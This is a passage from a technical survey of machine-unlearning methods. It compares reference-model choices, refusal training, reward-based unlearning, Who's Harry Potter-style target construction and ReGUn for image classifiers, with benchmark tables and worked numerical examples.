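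On Llama 3 8B with basic instruction training, DPO scored 18.2, compared with 27.3 for soft updates to the reference and 27.7 for hard updates. But the DPO score came from the SimPO paper and may be a weak baseline. Yuan and colleagues, who tuned both methods on the same model and data, got 24.3 for DPO and 31.8 with an updated reference. On their other three models, updating the reference added between 1.4 and 5.8 points. Updating the reference seems to help, but the size of the gain varies a lot.

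The best interval for replacing the reference also varies between models. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained for about 1,250 steps, replacing the reference every 64 steps did worse than DPO, winning 29.6% of comparisons and losing 51.0%. Replacing it every 1,024 steps, and so only once, won 42.8% and lost 34.6%. On Llama 3, the best interval was 32 steps, and intervals shorter than 16 made training unstable.

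### When the reference ranks the answers wrongly

None of these changes fully solves a problem that Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. Suppose the reference favours the worse answer by 3 nats and the current model favours it by 1. With β = 1, DPO's weight has already fallen to 0.12 because the model has improved on the reference, even though it still ranks the answers wrongly. Fan and colleagues make a closely related criticism of NPO.

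Better references reduce the problem only partly. Even a Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO ranked about 45% of the training pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, therefore keeps the reference where it ranks a pair correctly and otherwise treats it as neutral. With the SimPO-trained model as its reference, HyPO scored 34.7 on Llama 3 8B with basic instruction training, compared with 24.3 for DPO and 30.7 for SimPO. With the ordinary reference it scored 29.3, so the better reference added about 5 points.

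### What carries over to unlearning

In ordinary DPO, the reference is unreliable at ranking answers but produces fluent and mostly useful text, so staying near it protects the model. In unlearning, the starting model offers this protection only on the retain set. None of the DPO studies tested unlearning, so most of their lessons apply to it only by inference.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) directly supports the lesson about tuning. It reports that unlearning results depend strongly on the settings, and that the criterion for choosing them can change the ranking of methods. In *OpenUnlearning*, for example, SimNPO's large lead depends on the privacy score. If the overall score includes only memorisation and utility, NPO scores 0.69 and SimNPO 0.49.

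However, tuning doesn't always bring NPO, the method with a reference, up to SimNPO's level. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) searched over NPO's learning rate, β, training length and forget-loss weight, then compared it with SimNPO on TOFU over five random seeds. On one forget set, average forget quality was 0.79 for NPO and 0.75 for SimNPO. On another, it was 0.19 for NPO and 0.54 for SimNPO. SimNPO also kept more utility on that set, although one of its five runs failed the forget-quality test with a score of 0.003.

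The benefit of a stronger reference should not carry over to unlearning, because a more capable model may have learned the forget set better. If it gives a forget answer 20 nats more log-probability than the starting model does, NPO with β = 0.1 would begin with a weight of 0.24 instead of 1 and unlearn too little. NPO could instead use a reference that has learned less of the forget set but is otherwise as similar as possible to the starting model. Similarity probably matters because differences in style or vocabulary would also change the reference's probabilities, and NPO has no way to separate these changes from those caused by differences in knowledge.

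The unlearning counterpart of Pre-DPO would be to run NPO once, then start again from the original model with the unlearned model as the reference. Suppose the first run lowered one answer's log-probability by 40 nats and another's by only 5. With β = 0.1, their weights at the start of the second run would be 1.96 and 1.24. Favouring what was easy to learn makes sense with preference data, where some pairs are mislabelled or too hard, but less sense in unlearning, where the answers that are hard to forget must also be removed. The second run would also tend to repeat any excessive forgetting in the first, because an answer's weight stays above 1 until its probability has fallen as far as it did before.

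Updating the reference looks harmful for NPO. Each hard update resets the weight to 1 for every forget answer, including those already forgotten, and updating at every step turns NPO into gradient ascent. DPO can tolerate resets better because it also raises the probability of a preferred answer. When Gorbatovski and colleagues compared models equally far from the initial one, those trained with updated references gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the rejected answers. That is acceptable in a chat model, but unlearning aims to remove the rejected answer. An updated reference would also be a poor anchor on the retain set, since it would include any damage already done to the model.

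*CALIBURN* (2026) also argues that a fixed reference becomes outdated as the model changes. It uses a reference that rises as a forget token becomes less likely, whereas an updated copy of the model would fall.

HyPO's rule may transfer best to unlearning with refusals, where the starting model ranks nearly every pair wrongly because it gives the memorised answer a higher probability than "I don't know". When training raised the refusal's log-probability by 30 nats without lowering the answer's, DPO's weight dropped to 0.047. If the refusal had started 40 nats below the answer, HyPO's weight would still be 0.73, and it would fall below one half only once the refusal became more likely than the answer.

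## Fixed answers and rewards in place of a reference model

NPO and its successors lower the probability of an answer without specifying what the model should say instead. Other methods set a target for the model's behaviour on forget questions, either by training it to imitate a written answer or by rewarding any answer that meets a condition. These methods don't need a reference model to determine when an answer is unlikely enough, but most still use a second model during training, and its faults affect the result.

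### JensUn: learning a refusal

Singh and colleagues, who blamed SimNPO's damage on unchecked drift, built their own method, JensUn, around a fixed refusal. For each forget question, Singh and colleagues repeat the words "No idea" until the string is as long as the original answer, then train the model to predict that string token by token. They measure the distance to the target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each of two distributions with their average:

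$$JSD(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Neither P nor Q can be more than twice M for any token, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693. Here the target puts all its probability on one token. As the model's probability for that token, q, rises from 0 to 1, the divergence falls from 0.693 to zero.

Ordinary training on a refusal amounts to minimising a KL divergence, which also has a floor at zero. The useful difference is in the gradient, whose total push on the logits is 2(1 − q) for KL and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JSD.

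| Probability of the refusal token | Push under KL | Push under JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The starting model rarely answers "No idea", so the KL forget loss has its largest gradient at the first step, while the JSD forget loss has almost no gradient there. The retain loss is the JSD between the current model and the starting model on retain data. Because the two models are identical at first, the retain loss has no gradient to counteract a strong forget loss. Singh and colleagues found that the KL version damaged the model's general replies early and that further training did not repair them.

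JensUn removes the starting model from the forget loss but still uses it as a teacher on the retain set. The retain loss therefore trains the new model to copy the starting model's mistakes too, and if a retain question draws out a fact that was meant to be forgotten, the loss trains the new model to keep it.

On the LPF facts, JensUn cut the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's forget accuracy from 76% to 0%. Retain accuracy fell from 60% to 56%, and the win rate was 0.48, almost the ideal 0.5. The KL version cut forget accuracy to 1%, but its retain accuracy was 51% and its win rate 0.36, so the choice of divergence mattered mainly for limiting damage. The wording of the refusal mattered little, as "Don't know that" also brought forget accuracy to 0%. On RWKU's question-answering part, forget accuracy fell from 79% to 6%, but retain accuracy fell from 61% to 42%.

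Singh and colleagues then tested relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned models on unrelated data or on the LPF retain set. The table gives forget accuracy in per cent.

| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL version | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
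| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With its default 200 unlearning steps, JensUn resisted later training on the retain set no better than RMU. Doubling the steps made it more resistant but hardly helped the other methods. Even after 1,000 steps of training on the forget questions from two of the five topics, a JensUn model answered only 15% of the forget questions from the other three. Refusal training does not always work this well, as plain fine-tuning on refusals left forget accuracy at 75% on RWKU.

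### FLAT: a template against the forget answer

JensUn's forget loss uses nothing from the original answer except its length. FLAT (forget data only loss adjustment) uses the answer itself. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, pair each forget answer with a template, such as a refusal or an irrelevant reply, and minimise

$$L_{FLAT}=-g^*(P_e)+f^*\!\left(g^*(P_f)\right)$$

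*GUARD* (2025), which describes FLAT among earlier methods, defines P_e and P_f as the model's average probabilities for the tokens of the template and of the forget answer. The functions g* and f* come from an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes KL and JSD. For KL, the usual functions are g*(v) = v and f*(u) = e^(u−1), so the loss is e^(P_f − 1) − P_e. If P_f is 0.9 and P_e is 0.1, the loss is 0.80. The loss cannot fall below about −0.63 because both averages are between 0 and 1.

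With these functions, FLAT closely resembles WGA. Its loss uses probabilities rather than their logarithms, so each forget token gets WGA's weight with α = 1, multiplied by a factor shared by the whole answer. Template tokens get the same kind of weight, so a refusal that the model rarely produces gains probability slowly at first, much as in JensUn.

The first version of the FLAT paper compares nine methods, of which only FLAT and gradient ascent need neither retain data nor a reference model. Wang, Wei and colleagues reported that FLAT forgets better than existing methods and loses little utility on TOFU, MUSE and a Harry Potter dataset. But the result depends heavily on the templates. They are used to train the model how to answer a forget question, and no term in the loss trains it to keep answering similar questions about other people properly.

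### Refusing and not knowing

On TOFU, a retrained model guesses instead of refusing. A model that has learned to refuse may still store the fact without stating it.

In the three-city example, refusal training raises the probability that the answer starts with "No idea". It does not directly change how the model ranks Karachi, Lima and Oslo once an answer has begun "The author was born in". Someone who can make the model start its answer that way might still get Karachi, whereas the retrained model would give each city a probability of one third. JensUn's results on paraphrases and relearning suggest that in practice its training changes more than how the answer starts, although its loss does not require this.

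A refusal can also reveal what was removed. When Singh and colleagues checked 4,000 answers to retain questions related to the forget set, only 4.2% were refusals or broken text. This low rate is good for utility, but it makes each refusal more informative. If a model answers other questions about the Cod Wars but replies that it has "no idea" about one detail, an outsider can guess that someone removed that detail. If a company removed the data because a person asked it to, the refusal discloses that request. Revealing a removal may be acceptable for hazardous knowledge, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) deliberately adds a refusal step at answer time to a method that also erases knowledge.

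*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) measures how easily an attacker who sees only a model's responses can tell forget questions from others. The best score is 1. On the 10% TOFU task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, DPO, which normally teaches refusals on this benchmark, scored 0.71. NPO scored 0.87 and SimNPO 0.91, but WGA and RMU, which do not teach refusals, scored only 0.48. Strange answers can therefore expose forget questions as much as refusals do. NPO and SimNPO also scored only about 0.60 for retained knowledge, compared with DPO's 0.98, and an attacker has less contrast to detect when a model answers every question badly.

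Even perfect unlearning leaks some information to an attacker who has both the original and the unlearned model. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that comparing the two allows stronger attacks than querying the original alone, including in tests on image classifiers where the unlearning was done by retraining. A refusal is worse in one respect, because an outsider can notice it without having seen the original model.

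### CiPO: a different answer with its own reasoning

*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) trains models to give a different answer instead of refusing, partly because of the privacy risk of refusals. The method is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Their reasoning can still contain the fact when the final answer is a refusal.

The starting model first writes a false answer to each forget question, then a chain of reasoning that leads to it without using the forgotten fact. After some ordinary training on these counterfactual texts, each round pairs them with fresh responses from the current model. The loss in round t is

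$$L_t=\mathbf{1}(t>T)\,L_{SimPO}+\alpha L_{NLL}+\omega L_r$$

where T is the number of warm-up rounds. The SimPO term makes the counterfactual text more likely per token than the model's own latest response, the NLL term is ordinary training on the counterfactual text, and L_r protects behaviour on the retain set. Because the rejected responses are new each time, training continues to target whatever the model still reveals.

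Li, Chen and Ding chose SimPO partly because it doesn't use a reference model, which they argue might still encode the association being unlearned. The argument has some merit, since such a reference could cause the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues describe. But Li, Chen and Ding's ablation removes the SimPO term and never replaces it with DPO, so it doesn't show whether a reference model would have made the results worse.

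The starting model writes every replacement answer. This keeps the new text close to the model's usual style, and they argue that it makes training more stable. But the starting model still holds the unwanted knowledge and must keep it out of what it writes. If a fact slips into the counterfactual reasoning, the model is trained to repeat it. The false answers may also contradict one another across questions.

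A test on real people used 260 questions about public figures that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had memorised, and half of them were then unlearned. R²MU extends RMU to reasoning text, and ReasonedIDK trains the model to reason its way to "I don't know".

| Method | Forget questions answered correctly, % | Leakage in the reasoning (lower is better) | Retain questions answered correctly, % |
|---|---|---|---|
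| Starting model | 80.0 | 0.79 | 79.1 |
| Direct refusal | 26.4 | 0.25 | 39.3 |
| ReasonedIDK | 55.0 | 0.53 | 49.6 |
| R²MU | 34.9 | 0.45 | 70.4 |
| CiPO | 31.8 | 0.44 | 81.5 |

CiPO has the best balance, but it still leaves nearly a third of the forget answers and more than half of the leakage in the reasoning.

After CiPO was used to unlearn 10% of the data in R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 62% to 59%. With NPO and each of the three refusal methods, the score was 0. These baseline results look odd because NPO's scores match those of the benchmark's ready-made starting model, which had already collapsed, with 0% on GSM8K and 23.6% on MMLU. Li, Chen and Ding say they trained a healthier starting model and used it throughout, so the match is unexplained.

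Training a model on a counterfactual answer does not make it respond as an ignorant model would, either. If Lima replaces Karachi, training pushes the probability of Lima towards 1 instead of one third. The model then confidently gives a specific false answer, which could be a new harm when the question is about a real person.

### RULE: a reward for refusing

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, so nobody has to supply the exact text of a target answer. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for refusing questions about the material to be forgotten and for answering other questions normally.

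A starting model seldom refuses, so at first there would be almost nothing to reward. RULE therefore begins with ordinary training on refusals that name the target, such as "I'm not certain about Stephen King". The second stage adds boundary questions, which GPT-4o-mini writes by replacing the target with another well-known person, such as J.K. Rowling. On a forget question, an answer earns half a point for matching a phrase on a list of refusals and another half for naming the target. On a boundary question, it earns half a point for not refusing and another half for sharing enough words with the starting model's answer.

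The main version uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one question and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the question is about King's first novel and the model writes four answers.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Carrie | 0 | −1.41 |
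| Stephen King's first novel was Carrie | 0.5 | 0 |
| I don't know | 0.5 | 0 |
| I'm not familiar with Stephen King | 1 | 1.41 |

The training step makes the tokens of the last answer more likely and those of the first less likely. It limits how much any token's probability can change and subtracts a KL penalty. If all four rewards were equal, the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

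The table also shows a flaw in the reward, which gives a plain refusal and a complete correct answer the same score. "I'm not sure, but Stephen King's first novel was Carrie" would even earn the full point, because the program checks for a refusal phrase but not for the fact after it.

RULE depends on other models in three places. The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the first-stage model, which preserves that model's refusals, including any that are too broad. The starting model supplies the answers for boundary questions, so training rewards repeating that model's errors. GPT-4o-mini's output determines which neighbouring questions the trained model sees. Results on RWKU with Llama 3 8B, scored by overlap with the correct answers, show how much the first stage and the boundary questions matter.

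| Model | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) | Naturalness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| NPO with a KL penalty on retain data | 45.4 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 | 30.5 |
| RULE, first stage only | 57.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
| RULE without the first stage | 71.4 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| RULE with poor boundary questions | 19.9 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

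For the last row, Zhang, Jin and colleagues replaced the boundary questions with questions from another person's forget set, and the model began to refuse almost everything. With good boundary questions, RULE forgot much more than the baselines, with a moderate loss of retained knowledge. It used about 12% as much forget text and 8% as much retain text as they did.

The naturalness score, however, favours RULE, because the judge is instructed to give the highest mark for helpfulness to a refusal that names Stephen King and the lowest to "I don't know". RULE is trained to give refusals that name the person, from which an outsider can learn exactly whom the model has been trained to forget. Zhang, Jin and colleagues warn that unnatural answers can reveal unlearning, but a fluent refusal that names the person reveals more.

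On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, the RULE paper reports a retain score of 55.6, slightly above the 55.2 it lists for the starting model. Lee and colleagues gave that same starting score for the news half, but reported 66.9 for the books. RULE's score is about 11 points below the latter. Its knowledge score on the forget set was 0.9, far below the retrained model's 28.9.

### PURGE: a reward for leaving words out

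Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use a simpler reward and do not ask for refusals. Their method, PURGE, first asks the starting model questions about the target. GPT-4 then extracts names, titles and other revealing details from the answers, and the 50 most descriptive form a list of forbidden terms. The reward is 1 if an answer contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise. If only one of four sampled answers avoids them, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each.

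This lets the model guess, which is closer to what a retrained model does. When asked for King's first novel, a PURGE model answered *The Sun Also Rises*. But the reward does not detect near misses. When asked for the singer Marie Osmond's debut single, "Paper Roses", the model answered "Paper Rosie", which avoids the exact title but reveals nearly all of it.

The list limits what PURGE can remove, since an answer that reveals an unlisted fact earns full reward. Zaradoukas and colleagues had five models build the list for Stephen King and concluded that the choice of model was not critical, but the forget score ranged from 0.20 to 0.34 on direct questions and from 0.27 to 0.46 on fill-in-the-blank questions.

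On RWKU with Phi-3 Mini, PURGE forgot much less than NPO but did less damage to neighbouring knowledge.

| Model | Forget set, blanks | Forget set, questions | Forget set, adversarial prompts | Neighbouring knowledge, questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| PURGE | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

PURGE used about 1/22 as much forget text as NPO. It hardly worked on TOFU, where its forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 10⁻²² for the starting model and 10⁻¹⁰ for NPO. All three scores are far below the passing mark of 0.05.

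The reference model may explain part of this weakness. PURGE's loss includes a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, which the algorithm refreshes at the start of each round. Zaradoukas and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 0.05 from the starting model after training. By a theorem they cite, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the square root of half the divergence, here 0.158. They took this bound as a guarantee that the model would stay useful.

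The same theorem also limits forgetting, because whether an answer contains a forbidden term is a score between 0 and 1. If the divergence for whole answers to questions about the target is 0.05, as the paper's calculation assumes, the share of answers with a forbidden term can fall by at most 0.158. A penalty that keeps the model this close to its starting point on those questions therefore allows little forgetting. PURGE's three forget scores fell by 0.06, 0.10 and 0.12, while NPO's fell by 0.19 to 0.27.

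## Targets from altered inputs: Who's Harry Potter and its successors

Chen, Wang and Huang's first condition for a teacher was that it had not trained on the forget data. Some later methods use the starting model as the teacher even though it has trained on that data, but change the text or image it receives so that its prediction no longer draws on the unwanted knowledge. The model being unlearned then learns to make that prediction for the original input. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used this idea in *Who's Harry Potter?* to remove the Harry Potter books from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

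### The Harry Potter method

Eldan and Russinovich had two objections to gradient ascent. If a sentence in the books ends "My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" only makes "Hermione" the most likely word. They wanted to replace each token with the one that a model not trained on the books would predict. They called this the generic prediction and combined two ways of estimating it.

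The first begins by making the model know the books better. They trained a copy of the starting model for three more epochs on the books and on a million tokens of synthetic discussion about them. This reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing in the prompt mentions Harry Potter. If a token's logit rises during this extra training, the token probably has something to do with the books, so they subtracted a multiple of the rise:

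$$v_{generic}=v_{start}-\alpha\,\max\left(0,\;v_{reinforced}-v_{start}\right)$$

Each v is a model's list of next-token logits, and α was 5. The maximum sets negative differences to zero, because only a rise in a logit indicates a link to the books.

Take the text "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", with invented logits for four possible next words.

| Next word | Starting model | Reinforced model | Result without clipping | Result with clipping |
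|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Hermione | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| his | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| of | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Without clipping, the generic prediction is the ungrammatical "of", because its logit happened to drop during the extra training and the formula turns that drop into a gain of 5. With clipping, it is "his", which could begin "his friends" or "his teacher". Eldan and Russinovich found that clipping gave better results.

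A weakness of clipping is that the result depends partly on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on what either model predicts. For example, adding 1 to all of the reinforced model's logits would leave its probabilities unchanged, but the clipped formula would then give "his" a value of 0 and "of" a value of 1.

Eldan and Russinovich describe two ways this target fails. Sometimes the two models rank the characters differently. If extra training lowers Ron's logit from 8 to 7 and raises Hermione's from 7 to 9, the formula leaves Ron at 8 and drops Hermione to −3, so Ron becomes more likely than before. In other cases, the prompt already contains a character's name and the starting model is almost certain of the answer, so extra training makes hardly any difference, leaving little to subtract.

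The second way of estimating the generic prediction deals with these cases by changing the text. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to list the distinctive expressions in passages from the books and suggest a generic replacement for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Jon" for "Harry", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They made these replacements in the books, ran the starting model on the altered text and used its predictions as targets for the original text. They wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic while leaving the name itself in the model's vocabulary.

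The full method measures how far each token's logit rises from the starting model on the altered text to the reinforced model on the original text. It then subtracts five times that rise from the starting model's logit. Suppose that after "Jon went back to class where he saw", the starting model gives Ron a logit of 2, Hermione 1 and "his" 6. The reinforced model's logits for the original sentence are still 9, 8 and 5. Ron and Hermione each rise by 7, so they end up at −33 and −34, while "his", which did not rise, stays at 6. The comparison now picks out both characters even if the extra training taught the reinforced model nothing new about them.

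Replacing names also made early versions of the unlearned model inconsistent. Given the passage "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model would learn to predict "Jon" as the second name even though the first was still "Harry". Eldan and Russinovich therefore left each replaced term out of the loss after its first appearance in a passage, and lowered the logits of replacements that had already appeared.

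Finally, Who's Harry Potter kept only the highest-scoring token at each position and trained the starting model for about 150 steps to predict it from the original text. As with CiPO's false answers, this training pushes the model towards giving one token all the probability, even if several were almost equally likely.

### What the method removed

Eldan and Russinovich measured familiarity with the books by having the model complete 300 prompts. GPT-4 sorted the completions, and those that revealed details unique to the books counted five times as much as those that only shared their themes. They also inspected the final model's completions by hand, because GPT-4 made mistakes. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 within 80 steps. After 120 steps, scores on seven general benchmarks were 0.6 to 2.6 points lower. The most likely word after "Harry Potter studies" changed from "magic"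 to "the".

Each half of the method did worse alone, but name replacement accounted for most of the forgetting. Subtraction alone reduced familiarity much less and failed completely on basic prompts, such as one about Harry's best friends. Name replacement alone could reach the same familiarity score as the full method, but its benchmark scores were lower, mostly by one or two points.

The unlearned model kept some knowledge of the books. When asked for famous fictional schools, it still listed Hogwarts but attributed it to a different series. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that such remnants came from material about films, merchandise or theme parks, which their forget set didn't cover. They also noted that the books were unusually easy to target because they contain many invented names, and that GPT-4 had probably used its own knowledge of the books to build the dictionary. They expected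 non-fiction to be harder to unlearn, since it has fewer distinctive terms and its ideas are more abstract.

They released the model so that others could test it. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* and found much more knowledge in it than the familiarity score suggests. Its familiarity stayed below the starting model's in all their tests, but it answered trivia questions about the books roughly as well, and its internal activations held about as much of the relevant knowledge. It had also become less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology.

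Lynch and colleagues argue that the familiarity score suits this method particularly well, because a high score requires text full of Harry Potter terms and the training targets steer the model away from those terms. Their results suggest that the method changed how the model continues a story more than what the model knows.

The low scores for "Who's Harry Potter" in MUSE come from a test of only the subtraction half of the method. Lee and colleagues applied subtraction to probabilities instead of logits, without clipping, each time the model chose a token, and never trained the model on altered text. On the books, this reduced verbatim recall to 18.0, close to the retrained model's level, but knowledge of the forget set fell by less than 4 points, to 55.7, nearly twice the retrained model's score. On the news articles, knowledge of the forget set fell to 21.2, but knowledge of the retain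 set also fell by almost half, to 28.3. The result on the books fits Eldan and Russinovich's finding that subtraction does little by itself, but it doesn't show how well the full method works.

### One substitute name or twenty

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, kept the other half of the method, name replacement, and asked what its target estimates. They studied the narrower task of forgetting one person without forgetting everything else in the documents about that person. A model that forgets where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born should still know that his birthplace, Rantzau, is in Holstein. Name replacement suits this task because it leaves the names of places and other people unchanged.

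They describe the problem in terms of cause and effect. Let X be the text so far, Y the next token and E the facts about Wattenbach. These facts influenced both the text so far and the words that follow it, so E is a confounder, a common cause of the two. The target should reflect only what the text itself implies about the next token, which one can recover by averaging over every set of facts that Wattenbach might have had:

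$$p(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_e p(Y\mid X=x,E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The notation do(X = x) means that the text is set to x from outside, so that it no longer carries information about E. The starting model directly supplies only one term of the sum, the one for the true facts. Liu and colleagues estimate other terms by giving Wattenbach the facts of other people. For each substitute, they follow three steps:

1. They replace Wattenbach's name in the text with the substitute's.
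2. They run the starting model on the altered text, with an added instruction to complete a passage about the substitute.
3. In the resulting prediction, they move any probability on the substitute's name back to Wattenbach's.

They repeat this with 20 names, average the predictions with equal weights, and train the model to match the average by minimising the KL divergence at every token. In this account, the Harry Potter method's name replacement is the special case that uses only one substitute name.

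The three-city example shows why the number of names matters. Suppose that, with three substitute names, the starting model gives Karachi, Lima and Oslo these probabilities.

| Substitute | Karachi | Lima | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Training on the first substitute alone would make the model predict that the author probably came from Lima. The average of the three predictions is close to the one third per city that a model with no information about the author would give, although no single prediction is.

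Liu and colleagues built a test set from the Wikipedia pages of 100 lesser-known people, with 476 questions about them, 1,826 about other subjects linked from their pages, and 493 about unrelated celebrities. They compared their method with the original name replacement and with a version that has the same repairs but uses only one replacement name. All three used Llama 2, and GPT-4 scored the answers on scales from 0 to 1.

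| Method | Facts kept private | Quality of answers | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Original name replacement | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| One name, with repairs | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Twenty names, with repairs | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The repairs account for most of the gain in privacy, and using more names improved answer quality. Restoring the original name in the third step keeps the model from suddenly changing the subject, an error that also affected the Harry Potter method. Without that step, a model trained with Donald Trump as the substitute for the actress Dany Robin answered a question about her birth name with his. The added instruction helps when the rest of the passage conflicts with the substitute's real life. Removing it led to more invented facts and made the forgotten knowledge easier to extract.

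Surprisingly, the model learned to say that it had no information, although its training documents were all Wikipedia text and contained no refusals. When asked about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, the model trained with the original name replacement invented a Swiss-Italian mathematician, while the one trained with 20 names replied that it couldn't find anyone by that name. Liu and colleagues explain that averaging flattens the prediction, so no particular fact stands out and an admission of ignorance becomes more likely. In 30 runs for each number of names, results improved and varied less as the number grew.

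This flatness is a disadvantage when the aim is to imitate a retrained model. On the 10% TOFU task, the one-name and 20-name versions had the best forget quality of all methods tested, without using retain data, but the one-name version came closer to the retrained model. A retrained model tends to guess one answer confidently, as the one-name target does, whereas the 20-name average gives the true and false answers similar probabilities. On the 5% task, NPO had better forget quality than either version, but it used retain data and kept less utility.

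### Held-out images as the substitute

An image classifier has no name to replace, so Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, substitute whole images. Their method, ReGUn, assumes that an unlearned model should treat a forgotten image as the starting model treats images it has never seen. It needs a held-out set of labelled images that nobody used to train the starting model. Each training step works as follows:

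1. Draw a batch of forget images and a batch of retain images.
2. Draw held-out images with the same number from each class as the forget batch.
3. Run the frozen starting model on the held-out images and average its predictions into one distribution, q.
4. Update the current model so that its prediction for every forget image moves towards q, while ordinary training continues on the retain images.

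With B_f and B_r as the forget and retain batches, the loss is

$$L=\frac{\lambda_f}{|B_f|}\sum_{x\in B_f} D_{KL}\left(q\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)-\frac{\lambda_r}{|B_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_r}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where λ_f and λ_r set the balance between forgetting and retention. Suppose a forget batch contains two cats and a ship. The starting model gives one held-out cat a 0.9 probability of being a cat and 0.1 of being a dog, gives another 0.7 and 0.3, and is certain about a held-out ship. The average is 0.53 for cat, 0.13 for dog and 0.33 for ship. All three forget images get this target, so the loss pushes the picture of the ship towards "probably a cat".

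This makes the target a much cruder picture of unseen behaviour than the description suggests. In the main experiments by Mirlach and colleagues, the forget images are a random sample of all classes. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a batch of 128 images, the average is roughly 10% for each class. This is nearly the same as the uniform targets they contrast it with, which give every class the same probability. When the forget set is 10% of the data, a retrained model classifies about 94% of the forget images correctly. ReGUn's final model classifies 97% of them correctly, so it clearly doesn't reach its target, and the retain term must account for much of the model's behaviour.

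The results are nevertheless good. The table gives the average difference from the retrained model, in percentage points, over four measures: accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the success rate of an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. The smaller network, ResNet-18, was tested on CIFAR-10, and the larger one, Swin-T, on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

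| Task | Starting model | Best of nine other methods | ReGUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, forget 1% | 3.88 | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10, forget 10% | 3.88 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10, forget 50% | 4.79 | 1.77 | 1.48 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, forget 1% | 19.21 | 3.73 | 5.82 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, forget 10% | 19.58 | 5.93 | 3.05 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, forget 50% | 23.58 | 3.32 | 1.37 |

ReGUn came first in four cases and second in the other two. When a simpler attack replaced the main one in the average, ReGUn came first only on the two larger Tiny-ImageNet tasks. It also lost some general accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% of the data to forget, it classified 52.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 59.3% for the retrained model.

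Mirlach and colleagues also tried the retrained model as the teacher, querying it on the same kind of held-out images. It had no consistent advantage over the starting model, and the average difference was the same or slightly larger in five of the six cases. They traced this to the averaging. The two teachers disagree about individual held-out images, but only 3% to 11% of that disagreement remains in the averaged target. Switching teachers changed the target less than drawing a different batch of held-out images did. Almost any competent classifier would produce much the same average, so the experiment shows that ReGUn makes little use of what distinguishes one reference from another, not that a better reference is useless.

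Other experiments fit this reading. Matching the classes when drawing held-out images usually made little difference, though it sometimes helped. On CIFAR-10, ReGUn worked about as well with a tiny fraction of the 4,500 held-out images. On Tiny-ImageNet, about 1% of the 9,000 held-out images gave most of the benefit.

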